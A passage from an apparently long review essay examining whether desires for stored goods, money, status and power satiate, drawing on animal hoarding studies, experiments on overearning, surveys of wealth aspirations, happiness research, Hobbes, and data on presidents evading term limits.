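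Most people with hoarding disorder have no such injury. In 2012 Tolin and colleagues scanned people while they decided whether to keep or shred junk mail. People with hoarding disorder had unusually high activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the frontal lobes' inner surface, when the mail was their own, and unusually low activity when it was somebody else's. They seem to have difficulty making decisions about their own things. Either this difficulty or the loss of a restraint on collecting could fill a house.

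### Does hunger make people take things they can't eat?

Hunger makes people collect more food. According to Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues' 2013 review, people, like hamsters, don't typically overeat after going without food, but they buy more groceries the longer it has been since their last meal.

Xu, Schwarz and Wyer reported in 2015 that the effect extends to inedible objects. In five laboratory and field studies, hungrier people thought more readily of words related to acquiring, wanted more non-food objects, and took more of them. For example, they took more binder clips, even though they didn't like them any more than less hungry people did. The effect appeared both when objects were free and when people had to pay for them. If the effect is real, a regulated need can drive pursuit of something that doesn't satisfy it. Taking more binder clips would then not end the pursuit, though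 eating presumably would.

This result is best treated as unconfirmed, because it lacks a well-established independent replication and broader evidence points against it. A 2016 meta-analysis by Orquin and Kurzban found that low blood glucose made people more willing to pay and work for food, but less willing to pay and work for other things. Low glucose is not the same as feeling hungry, so the two findings could both be right. Still, the meta-analysis gives some reason to doubt that an empty stomach produces a general urge to acquire.

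### What stops a store from growing

Hoarding subsides in rats and hamsters once they regain weight, and jays become less interested in caching something they have just cached. Coal tits are the best animal candidates for the first test. If their motivation to hoard is always high, a well-fed tit would stop only when it ran out of nuts or hiding places. O'Hagan's birds had limited nuts and time, so testing this would take something like Olds's 48-hour sessions.

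The setpoint in Gosselin and Cabanac's rats doesn't meet the second test, because it rose as the rats grew and not because they had reached the previous one. Honeybees are a closer match, since they hoard more when they have more empty comb. But filling one comb doesn't create another. Either a beekeeper adds it or the colony has to make wax to build it, and eventually the hive is full.

Storing food for an uncertain winter comes closest to meeting the third test, in which a limited end calls for unlimited means. The nutcracker has to survive the winter and raise its young, and it appears to keep collecting as long as there are seeds. It isn't known whether it would stop if the seeds never ran out. Some people with hoarding disorder meet the test more clearly. They keep things in case they need them one day, and owning thousands of them doesn't make it easier to throw the next one out. Others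 keep things for sentimental reasons or because they hate waste, and for them the objects aren't a means to safety.

Hardly any hoarder seems to want the largest possible store, which the last test would require. A person with hoarding disorder typically wants to keep each particular object, and the total is a by-product that they may be ashamed of. Even a collector who wants every stamp ever printed has a goal that could be completed.

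Hoarding can displace other activities in animals, though usually only for a season. At the height of the harvest, nutcrackers spend nearly all their time among the pines collecting seeds. The underfed female golden hamsters spent less time with males as their hoarding increased, and returned to them as it subsided. In people, hoarding can displace other activities for decades, because the objects fill the space where a person would cook, wash or sleep. In Tolin's 2008 survey, roughly one in ten people who hoarded had been evicted or threatened with eviction.

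## Money beyond what people can use

Money keeps, takes up no space and buys almost anything, whereas buried seeds rot or get stolen and are only good for eating. A person who has had enough of one thing can therefore want more money to buy another. But most people, when asked, name an amount that would be enough, and people who win money tend to work a little less. To reconcile these facts, we need to know whether the amount people consider enough stays the same once they have it.

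### Why some need is usually unmet

A conditioned reinforcer is something that has become rewarding because it comes with other rewards or buys them. The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained why money is an unusually strong one in a 1953 chapter that now circulates as the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Operant Behavior* (2014). Food rewards only somebody who is hungry, but money can be exchanged for many things, and its owner is likely to lack at least one of them at any given moment.

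Suppose a person has ten needs, each unmet 30% of the time and independently of the others. A reward that serves one need is useful 30% of the time, compared with 83% for a reward that serves five and 97% for a reward that serves all ten. Skinner called rewards that serve many needs generalised reinforcers, and included attention, approval and other people's submission among them.

This explains why money rarely loses its appeal, but not why it would appeal to a person who can already meet all ten needs for life. For that case, Skinner had a second claim, that generalised reinforcers keep working even when the rewards behind them stop coming, so a miser may starve rather than part with money. In a later book, quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, he wrote that money reinforces people "even when they do not exchange it for other things".

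Rats can come to want a signal for its own sake. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then put the rats off sugar water by pairing it with a chemical that made them sick. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue.

However, such signals normally lose their power if nothing ever follows them, as the learning rule that Redish started from predicts. A miser who never spends should therefore gradually lose interest in money, but misers don't seem to. This may be because people, unlike rats, understand that they could still spend the money later. In that case the miser values money partly for what it would buy, and is more like other savers than Skinner's example suggests.

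Skinner's first claim has had little testing. Rigoli finds at best modest support for the idea that a signal paired with several rewards is worth more than a signal paired with one, but the survey cited for this is from 1966. *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) reports more favourable results. The researchers trained six pigeons to peck for small lights that served as tokens. Green lights bought food, red lights bought water and white lights bought either. Thirsty pigeons that had free grain in their home cages earned more white tokens than red or green ones. When white tokens took more pecks, the birds earned fewer of them and more of the others.

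So pigeons may value flexible tokens more. But the birds were always short of either food or water, and each row had only 12 lights. Nobody has shown that a pigeon with everything it needs would keep collecting tokens.

### Chocolates that nobody would eat

Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, and three colleagues tested in 2013 whether people keep earning when they can't use what they earn. In the main experiment of *Overearning*, participants sat at a computer and listened to pleasant piano music. They could press a button to interrupt it with an unpleasant noise, like wood being sawed (*Why You're Working Too Hard*, Chicago Booth Review, 2013). High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises and low earners got one for every 120. Afterwards, everyone had five minutes to eat their chocolates and had to leave the rest behind. They knew all this in advance,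 and the researchers told them to aim only to make themselves as happy as possible.

| | High earners | Low earners |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolates earned | 10.74 | 2.5 |
| Chocolates predicted | 3.75 | More than they earned |
| Chocolates eaten | 4.26 | At most 2.5 |
| Noises endured | About 215 | About 300 |

The last row follows from the chocolates earned. High earners needed only about 85 noises to earn the chocolates they ate, but they listened to about 130 more. They received six times as much for each noise as low earners, yet the two groups did similar amounts of work. Rats on cocaine, by contrast, adjust their injections to the dose. Hsee and colleagues concluded that people earn until they feel tired rather than until they have enough, and called this mindless accumulation.

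Accounts of the experiment differ on who made the prediction. HuffPost reports that the participants made it themselves before they started. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, the researchers asked a separate group. The second version is more plausible, because the association published the paper and a later experiment found that thinking about the right amount in advance largely prevents overearning.

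In that experiment, participants earned jokes and had to read all of them in three minutes. The best number was about 6.6, which leaves 27 seconds for each joke. People who started without prompting earned 11.3, leaving 16 seconds for each. Those first asked how many jokes they wanted earned 6.9 and were significantly happier at the end.

In another experiment, participants earned a chocolate for every ten noises they listened to. Some learned on reaching 12 chocolates that they couldn't earn any more, though they could still listen to the noise. This group chose more music and less noise than people without a cap, and rated themselves happier. The cap was about three times the number of chocolates people wanted to eat, so it didn't stop them from earning any they would have eaten.

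The behaviour analyst Andy Lattal objects in Aubrey Daniels International's *Overearning?* that Hsee never established what was rewarding the participants. Piling up chocolates might itself be rewarding, in which case the work was not mindless. The cap shows people didn't enjoy the noise, and if they had enjoyed piling up chocolates, the cap should have made them less happy. But Skinner did not think a reward has to be pleasant to keep somebody working. A growing count of chocolates might make people want to continue without giving them any enjoyment, a distinction similar to Berridge's between wanting and liking.

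Lattal also thinks the researchers generalised far too widely from a narrow task, and this objection is harder to answer. A person with a career has years to find out how much money is useful, while Hsee's participants had one short session. They could earn a spare chocolate by listening to only 20 brief noises, so they had little reason to work out when to stop. Hsee replies that the design deliberately removed every sensible reason to earn more, so that any overearning left must be real. He also told Chicago Booth Review that the results only suggest a possibility about ordinary life. That seems right, because the experiments show that people can keep earning more than they can use without any reason to, but not how much of anybody's actual earning happens this way.

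Working hours are consistent with overearning, though they don't prove it. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would need to work only 15 hours a week. Output per hour in the United States more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, but the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. At four times the output per hour, an American in 2012 could have produced as much as one in 1950 by working about 490 hours a year, or less than ten hours a week. But an American in 2012 might reasonably have preferred modern medicine and a bigger house to a 1950 standard of living with more free time.

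### A lottery for an ideal life

Economics textbooks often assume that people have unlimited wants. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people in 33 countries how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". To stop people worrying about how they would earn the money, the researchers presented the amounts as lottery prizes, with equal odds of winning each. The prizes started at $10,000 and increased tenfold at each step up to $100 billion, which at the time would have made the winner the richest person in the world.

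Between 8% and 39% of people in each country chose $100 billion, the amount everybody should have chosen if everybody's wants were unlimited. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Bain (2022) reports in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that most people in India and Russia chose $1 million or less.

Almost 40% of Indonesians chose the top prize, compared with fewer than 20% of people in Britain. It was more popular in countries that accept inequality and emphasise group life, although Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* reports that few people chose it in China, which does both. People who chose it tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were also more likely to say they would use the money to help others, but when they ranked their values, helping others mattered no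 more to them than to anyone else. Gender, education and social class made little difference.

A person who wins more than they want can give the rest away, so it is odd to turn down a larger prize that is just as likely. People who chose $10 million must have seen some drawback in having more, such as envy or responsibility, or thought it greedy to ask for more. Only the drawbacks would limit how much they want, since someone embarrassed to ask for more could still want it. We can't tell from the survey which reason they had, because no money was at stake.

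The limit most people chose is also far beyond their reach. Someone making $50,000 a year would need 200 years to earn $10 million, even if they spent nothing. A person who wants only that much may therefore behave throughout life like someone who wants unlimited money.

### When the target moves

Economists replied to Bain and Bongiorno by pointing to Richard Easterlin's work on how wants change as people get richer. Easterlin (2001) argued in *Income and Happiness* that people start adult life with fairly similar material aspirations, so those with more money are happier, but that their aspirations then rise with their income. Some of the evidence came from American surveys between 1975 and 1991 that showed people a list of ten goods, such as a second car, a holiday home and travel, and asked which they had and which they wanted. On average, people wanted about two more than they had, and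 Easterlin concluded that this gap stayed the same as income rose.

In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain answers that these analyses used narrow groups of people without a clear reason, and sometimes used education as a stand-in for income even though the surveys had recorded income. In *Are people’s economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed all 11,865 responses. About a third of people had no unfulfilled wants on the list, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.

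Journal reviewers objected that a list of ten goods leaves out most of what people might want. A person who has all ten will seem to want nothing, even if they are saving for a yacht. Bain considers this a double standard, since nobody had raised the same objection against Easterlin. Bain's complaint is fair, but a short list weakens Bain's conclusion more than Easterlin's because it misses the wants of people who already own a lot. The answers about wanting wealth in general don't have this problem and are better evidence for a limit.

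In the reanalysis, richer people had fewer unfulfilled wants, but Easterlin expects that too, because in his theory people with different incomes start out wanting similar things. His claim is about what happens to the same people over time, so to test it, researchers would have to follow people as they got richer and keep asking what they wanted.

The lottery survey has the same gap, since somebody can sincerely want $10 million today and want $20 million after getting it. People also seem bad at foreseeing such changes. In Hadley Cantril's surveys of 14 countries, published in 1965, adults under 30 expected to climb 2.2 steps on a ten-step ladder of happiness in the next five years, but thought they had climbed only 1.0 in the last five. Easterlin suggests this is because people imagine having more money while still wanting only what they want now. People can therefore want a limited amount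 at any one time and still keep raising their target.

Whether the income people consider sufficient stays above what they earn depends on how fast it rises as they earn more. Starting in the 1970s, the Dutch economist Bernard van Praag asked Europeans what income they would consider sufficient, and found that people with a 10% higher income gave a figure about 6% higher. Suppose somebody earning $40,000 thinks $60,000 would be enough. The table shows what they would consider enough at higher incomes if that figure rises 6% for every 10% increase in income, and if it rises in proportion to income.

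| Income | Enough, if the target rises more slowly | Enough, if it rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| $60,000 | $76,500 | $90,000 |
| $100,000 | $104,000 | $150,000 |
| $200,000 | $157,600 | $300,000 |

In the middle column, the person keeps raising the target but still catches up with it at about $110,000, while in the last column they never catch up.

Millionaires' desire for money seems more like an unbounded pursuit than a homeostatic drive. Grant Donnelly, Michael Norton and two colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires in two samples for a 2018 paper. Norton told *The Atlantic* that when he asked millionaires how much money they would need to be perfectly happy, people at every level of wealth said two or three times as much as they had. Those with more than $8 million in one sample, and more than $10 million in the other, were slightly happier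 than those with less.

However, the respondents at each level of wealth were different people. Someone who finds $2 million sufficient may retire and so never reach $20 million. If most people who make $20 million would never have been content with $2 million, the survey would show the same pattern even if nobody's target had changed.

### What lottery winners do

Lotteries distribute money at random among players, so they are a good test of how money affects the desire to earn more. Most winners keep working. Richard Arvey and colleagues reported in 2004 that about 85% of 117 American winners had done so, though those who had won more and cared less about work were more likely to stop.

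Lottery winners earn less from work after they win, though estimates of the drop vary. Guido Imbens and colleagues found in 2001 that winners in Massachusetts, who were paid in yearly instalments, earned about 11 cents less for each dollar of prize money they received a year. In a larger study of American tax records, published in 2024, Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found a reduction of about 50 cents. In Sweden, David Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1% of the prize.

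These results count against the idea that people earn regardless of what they already have, as Hsee's participants seemed to. They don't show that the winners who kept working still wanted more money. Many prizes are too small to retire on, and people work for company, for something to do, or because they like their job. Hsee deliberately removed such reasons by using a sawing noise.

### Fortunes that nobody spends

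The very rich seem to save more than they or their children could use. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, first circulated in 1998, the economist Christopher Carroll argued that their behaviour doesn't fit a model in which people save only so that they or their heirs can spend the money later. People who save for retirement should run down their wealth in old age, but the richest usually don't. Wanting to provide for children doesn't explain this well either, because rich people without children also tend to keep their money. Carroll thought the simplest model that fits is one in which people want wealth for itself, or for power or status that it provides without being spent.

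For this to explain why the rich save a larger share than others, the value of spending has to fall faster than the value of owning. We can illustrate this with a person in the last year of life, who has no further use for savings. Let $c$ be what they spend and $w$ what they leave unspent, and suppose they want to make this as large as possible:

$$-\frac{1}{c} + \ln(w + 100)$$

One more unit of spending is worth $1/c^2$, and one more unit of wealth is worth $1/(w+100)$. The person spends until the two are equal.

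| Total money | Spent | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 56 | 12 | 44 | 79% |
| 320 | 20 | 300 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 99% |

All four people have the same preferences. The first spends everything and seems to care only about consumption, while the last looks like a miser. A desire for wealth itself could therefore be common but show only in the behaviour of people rich enough to act on it. In this model, each addition to a person's wealth brings less benefit than the one before, but the benefit never reaches zero.

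The model describes how rich people save but doesn't prove why. Old people also keep money in case they need years of expensive care, although this can hardly explain keeping a billion dollars. A fortune can also grow without its owner trying to enlarge it. At a return of 5% a year, $20 million brings in $1 million, so an owner who spends $400,000 ends the year $600,000 richer. In Norwegian records, Andreas Fagereng and colleagues found that rich and less rich households saved similar shares of their income when rises in the value of assets were left out. The rich got further ahead largely because they owned things that rose in value and didn't sell them.

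Growing wealth is weaker evidence of growing desire than it looks. Someone who leaves shares alone for thirty years may hardly think about money, and selling the shares would take effort and incur tax. Carroll's argument is strongest for people who could easily spend or give away their fortune but instead work long hours to add to it.

### Does happiness stop rising with income?

If more money stopped making people happier at some point, that might suggest a natural limit. The best-known estimate of that point comes from Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day emotional well-being stopped improving at an income of about $75,000 a year, although their overall rating of their lives kept rising. *Behavioral economics*, a paper on the happiness of investors, also cites a worldwide study by Jebb and colleagues that put the limit for overall life ratings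 at $95,000.

Later evidence mostly suggests that well-being keeps rising with income. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well‐Being and Income*, compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within countries, and found no income at which well-being stopped rising. Matthew Killingsworth collected over a million reports of how people felt during their day and found no plateau at $75,000. In 2023 he and Kahneman reanalysed those reports, with Barbara Mellers as referee. They found that happiness levelled off at about $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth of people and kept rising for everybody else.

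Happiness rises steadily with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of happiness. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 helps about as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000, although it takes twice as much extra money. Money satiates in the sense that each extra dollar adds less happiness than the one before, but nobody has found an income at which another dollar adds none.

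A separate dispute is whether economic growth makes whole countries happier. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026) accepts that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but argues that long-run growth doesn't make a country happier. Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while its average life satisfaction fell. O'Connor and Easterlin studied up to 123 countries, and even their largest estimate implies that an extra percentage point of growth a year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point.

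That last figure is weaker evidence against a link between growth and happiness than it seems, because an extra percentage point of growth a year for a century makes a country only about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, and one point on a ten-point scale is a large change in a national average. But it is the largest of their estimates, and O'Connor reports that the relationship was not statistically significant in either richer or poorer countries. Critics reply that happiness does rise with growth in shorter-term data, but O'Connor thinks those data mostly reflect recessions and recoveries.

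Money could make individuals happier without making countries happier if people's standards rise with their own past income, or if they compare themselves with others whose incomes are rising too. Studies of lottery winners help to separate these explanations. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues reported that 22 winners were no happier than their neighbours, which seemed to show that people get used to being rich. But in 2020 Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found that Swedes who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, with no sign that the effect was fading, though their day-to-day happiness had risen less. Their standards can't have risen enough to cancel the gain. Comparison with others fits better, because a lottery prize puts winners ahead of their neighbours, while economic growth usually raises the neighbours' incomes too.

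### Is any amount enough?

Money fails the first test for most people because it satiates. Lottery winners work less, and each extra dollar adds less to happiness than the one before. Hsee's high earners kept earning chocolates well past the point where more were useful to them, but they eventually stopped because they were tired. Investing removes that limit because people can get more money without doing anything.

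A rising target is more likely. People's idea of enough clearly goes up with their income, but van Praag's figures suggest that for ordinary earners it goes up more slowly than income does, which would let them catch it. The millionaires' answers suggest that some people never would. Until somebody follows the same people from modest wealth to great wealth, we can't tell how much of this is a moving target and how much is that people who always wanted more are the ones who get rich.

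Money fits the third test (unlimited means to a limited end) better than anything an animal stores. A nutcracker faces at most a few hard months, while a person may worry about decades of illness, unemployment or inflation. Money gives some protection against all of these, so someone who wants only to be safe can always find a reason to save more.

People differ in how much wealth they want. When surveyed about their ideal life, most people chose far less than $100 billion, the largest fortune on offer, but the share who chose it ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. Even those people may have had a limit, since the survey offered no larger amount. The way the very rich save is consistent with a desire for wealth that weakens but never ends.

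To earn money, people mainly give up leisure and time with others. They seldom give up food or sleep, though Skinner's starving miser is an exception. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* notes that people in high-earning households report more stress about time, and that in many rich countries the well-educated have had less leisure than others since the 1980s.

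## Status and power

People want money partly for things they can get only if they have more of it than others. A pay rise buys better food whatever the neighbours earn, but it won't buy the best house in the street if the neighbours all get the same rise. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" for something whose value to its owner depends on having more of it than others do. Status and power are largely positional, since not everyone in a group can be in charge.

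Keynes had already made a similar distinction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), between absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people's situation is, and relative needs, which we feel only if meeting them lifts us above other people. He thought people might soon meet their absolute needs, but that the relative ones "may indeed be insatiable" because they rise with the general level.

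### A race between modest people

Relative needs can produce unlimited growth even if nobody wants very much. Suppose two neighbours each have 100 and each wants 10% more than the other. The first moves up to 110, so the second now needs 121, and then the first needs 133. Each step adds 10%, so the level is about 10.8 times the starting level after 25 steps and about 117 times after 50. At every step, either neighbour could name a definite and quite modest amount that would be enough, and would stop there if the other stopped too.

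The race depends on how strongly each person responds to the other. If both are content with 90% of what the other has, neither tries to get more. If only half of each target depends on the neighbour, and the other half stays at the original 100, the two levels settle at about 111. Their levels grow without limit only if a rise in one person's level raises the other's target by at least as much.

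A race of this kind also wastes effort, because each person's step forward undoes the other's last gain. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the economist Robert Frank compares this to pollution and proposes a similar remedy, a charge on the activity that harms others.

### Do people want to be ahead?

In the 1990s, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. Respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both worlds. Harvard Magazine reports that 48% chose the first, giving up half their income to earn more than others. Respondents were much less concerned with whether they had more holiday than other people.

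A larger survey found less interest in being ahead. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany to choose between €3,000 a month where others got €2,000, and €4,000 where others got €6,000. Only 32.8% chose the first, although it cost them a quarter of their income, rather than half as in the earlier survey. The difference may be partly because people could express no preference, and partly because people at Harvard are unusual. The share who chose to be ahead was 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

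*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* objects that the answers depend on the survey's design, and that people's actual choices show more interest in real income. Migration seems to support this, since many people move from a poor country to a rich one where they earn more but rank lower. But Behringer and colleagues found that people who often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the higher relative income. So the question seems to measure a concern with relative standing, even if it exaggerates how much people would pay for it. It doesn't measure how big a lead they want, since someone who prefers €3,000 where others get €2,000 might be just as happy with €2,100.

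Christopher Boyce and two colleagues reported in 2010 that income rank predicts life satisfaction better than income does. They used seven years of a British household survey and calculated each person's rank as

$$R = \frac{i-1}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the comparison group and $i-1$ is the number who earn less. Somebody who earns more than 60 of the 100 other people in the group has a rank of 0.6. Once Boyce and colleagues took rank into account, neither a person's own income nor the group's average income helped to predict satisfaction. Alderson reaches a similar conclusion from American data and describes a "positional treadmill", on which people have to keep earning more to stay where they are.

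Rank can't be the whole explanation, though. The average rank is the same in every country, so if people cared only about rank, those in rich countries would be no happier on average than those in poor ones, but Stevenson and Wolfers found that they are happier.

Wanting a high rank also differs from wanting a lead of a certain size. The richest person in town can't rank any higher by earning more. They may still feel a need to earn more, but only because somebody else might catch up.

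### Does respect satiate?

Money is only one source of status, and psychologists have also studied the desire for status directly. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others. They distinguish it from power, which depends on controlling resources or being able to punish. For example, a boss who got the job through a relative may have considerable power but little status.

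"Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?" calls a motive fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, if it drives many kinds of behaviour, if it doesn't derive from another motive, and if it appears in all sorts of people. It concludes that the desire for status qualifies. In a study of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, for example, those who felt respected had higher well-being in every region. Another study followed business students into their first jobs and found that their happiness rose or fell with their status. Status isn't just popularity, because it still predicted well-being when researchers controlled for how accepted people felt.

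None of these criteria has anything to do with satiation. Hunger would meet all of them, and hunger switches off.

Experiments that give people status are more useful here. Blader and Chen told randomly chosen participants that they were among the most respected people in their industry, then had them negotiate. These participants cared more about getting respect from their opponent than other participants did. Robb Willer told some members of a laboratory group that the rest thought highly of them, and those members gave more to the group in the next round. Members who heard that their standing was middling gave less. Anderson and colleagues suggest that getting status may strengthen the desire for it, whereas drinking water reduces thirst.

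This is suggestive, but the experiments were short, and people who have just been given an important role may expect the treatment that goes with it. The review also reports that people will pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it, and a person can defend a rank fiercely without wanting a higher one.

Not everyone says they want to be at the top. In one laboratory study, 88% of participants wanted to rank first or second in their group. But when people considered groups they already belonged to, such as a workplace or a sports team, only 55% wanted to be at or near the top. Later experiments found that people opted for a lower rank when they thought the group expected it of them. Anderson and colleagues infer that these people would still prefer a high rank if they felt free to take it. That may be right, but in other studies some people said they would rather be an assistant in an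 art gallery than its owner, perhaps just because they didn't want the responsibility.

People can also get ahead by choosing whom to compare themselves with. Yap, Galinsky and Anderson found that most people would rather belong to the top profession in a middling organisation than to a middling profession in a top one. Since different groups value different things, the best singer in a choir and the best cook in a family needn't compete. This makes status less like the race between the two neighbours, who could compare only one thing and only with each other.

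### Hobbes on power

It is harder to escape a contest for power than a contest for status by joining a different group, because people who have power can use it against those who don't. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes attributed to everybody "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He explained this desire by insecurity rather than insatiable appetite. He thought that even people who would be content with moderate power seek more, because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping the means to live well.

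Hobbes defines power as a person's present means of obtaining some future good, so anyone who wants to keep living well needs some. How much they need depends on other people, because one person's power can cancel another's. (In an earlier work, Hobbes wrote that power is the excess of one person's power over another's, which makes it a positional good.) Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would be happy to live within modest bounds, but they can't tell who will attack them, and they won't survive for long if they only defend what they have. So they expand too, which gives their neighbours more reason to worry.

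The same two neighbours might instead each need 10% more than the other to feel safe. The numbers don't change, but neither enjoys being ahead, and both would be relieved if somebody else could guarantee their safety. Hobbes's solution was a ruler strong enough to do that. It would work much less well for two people who each wanted to feel superior.

### Freedom or control over others

If people mainly want power as a means to something else, they should want less of it once they have that thing. Joris Lammers and colleagues tested a version of this in nine studies published in 2016, with participants in Europe, the United States and India. They distinguished influence over other people from autonomy, or freedom from other people's influence. People who experienced their power as autonomy wanted more power, but experiencing it as influence didn't predict wanting more. Gaining autonomy reduced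 the desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

M. Ena Inesi and colleagues found something similar with choice. *It's All About Control*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of their work, reports that people who lack power want more choice, and people with plenty of choice strive less for power.

These results support Hobbes's view that people want power for what it protects. They also show that the desire can stop, which doesn't contradict him, because he argued that people keep seeking power when they can't rely on institutions such as police and courts to protect them. The participants presumably had that protection outside the laboratory, and no rival in the study was trying to take their autonomy away. A better test would offer people autonomy that somebody else could remove.

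The people in these studies weren't seeking influence, so the fact that gaining it didn't satisfy them doesn't show that they want unlimited influence.

This could still keep people seeking influence if they expect it to bring freedom. Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017), in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, combined new data on 298 people with existing data on 498, and found that people with more influence didn't tend to have more autonomy. Somebody who seeks a promotion to escape a boss may end up with ten subordinates and another boss, and may then want the next promotion for the same reason. Experience ought to correct the mistake eventually, as with the saccharin in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

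Averages may also hide a minority who do want control over others. *Allure of Power* (2025) notes that economists have largely ignored the appeal of this kind of power, although they have found that people will give up money to make their own decisions. Psychologists have studied it more. Suessenbach's *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* treats dominance as a separate motive from the desire to be admired or to lead. If a few people have a strong desire to dominate, we would expect them to be more common among people in high office than among participants in psychology studies.

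### Presidents who try to stay

Some presidents try to keep power when term limits require them to give it up. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) identified 234 occasions since 2000, across 106 countries, on which a president reached the end of the last term the constitution allowed. They found 60 attempts to get round the limit, of which 40 succeeded. Six of the 60 would have benefited a past or future president instead of the one in office. These figures put the rate of attempts at about 26%, although the
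 paper's text gives it as a third.

| Main method | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Getting courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president could control | 6 | 2 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

Resistance defeated 12 of the 15 amendments that failed. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had the support of his own party and two opposition groups, and the Senate had approved the amendment. Cartes gave up after protesters set fire to the Congress building. Four of the 12 presidents backed down quickly when they saw how unpopular the idea was, while the other eight pressed on, often by harassing their opponents.

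Only Colombia's constitutional court stopped a president's attempt to stay in office past the term limit, and courts played a part in 30% of the successful attempts. President Álvaro Uribe had already changed Colombia's constitution to get a second term, which ended in 2010, and the court stopped him from seeking a third. Other people usually stopped the attempts that failed, much as some foraging groups restrain members who try to take charge.

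Presidents who left on time may still have wanted to stay. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay but knew it would never work, and Versteeg and colleagues don't count this as an attempt. Presidents with no realistic chance will mostly not try, so 26% probably understates how many would have liked to stay. But trying for one more term doesn't prove that a president wants to rule for ever. When Rwanda's Paul Kagame agreed to stand again, he said he didn't think the country needed "an eternal leader", though the amendment that let him stand could keep him in office until 2034.

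Fear of leaving may explain some of this. A former president has enemies, and the next government controls the police. Versteeg and colleagues cite Alexandre Debs's finding that leaders are more likely to step down if they know they will be treated well afterwards. Hobbes would predict this, but it would be surprising if leaders simply had an insatiable desire to rule. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey limits that allow them to return later. This fits either explanation, since a president who loves power and one who fears losing it would both rather leave for five years than for good.

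The survey excluded presidents whose terms hadn't ended by August 2018, so it leaves out Xi Jinping, who began a third term in 2023. El Salvador abolished its presidential term limits in 2025. Donald Trump suggested that year that he was open to a third term (Mulholland, 2025, *The Twice and Future President*), although the US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice.

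### How typical are people at the top?

Anderson and colleagues point out that some people seek power and others actively avoid it, whereas nearly everybody seems to want status. A career with several promotions tends to select people who seek power, so presidents are a poor guide to how much power most people want.

Suppose one person in 100 wants power without limit, and such people are five times as likely as others to win each promotion. They would make up about 5% of people with one promotion, 20% of those with two, and 56% of those with three. Selection can therefore make a rare trait the usual one after three promotions, even if nobody's desires change. Elections don't prevent this. Leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts to evade term limits.

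So Lammers's results and the presidents' behaviour needn't conflict. Most people may want only enough power to run their own lives, while the people who compete hardest for high office want more. Holding office may also increase the desire for it, as being given status seemed to do in the negotiation experiment. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure how much power people want before and after they take office.

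Selection strengthens Hobbes's argument, because the argument doesn't require many people who enjoy conquest. If one such person runs a country, the neighbouring countries have to arm, however modest their own leaders are.

### Content to stop if the others would

The evidence on the first test, satiation, is mixed. Autonomy reduced people's desire for power, so for many people that desire satiates. Status may be different, since people cared more about it after getting some. But nobody has repeatedly raised a person's status, as Olds repeatedly gave rats current, to find out whether the person values each increase as much as the last.

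Status and power can pass the second test, for a rising target, when people want to be ahead of rivals who respond. Each rival's success raises the other's target. Unlike a rat's setpoint for cocaine, this target has no physiological ceiling, but it can suddenly stop rising if one rival loses interest or moves away.

Power also passes the third test, for unlimited means to a limited end, more clearly than money does. Arming against a neighbour gives the neighbour a reason to arm, so the precaution creates some of the danger it was meant to remove, whereas saving against illness doesn't make illness more likely. If a state or a treaty reliably protects both neighbours, neither needs unlimited power to be safe.

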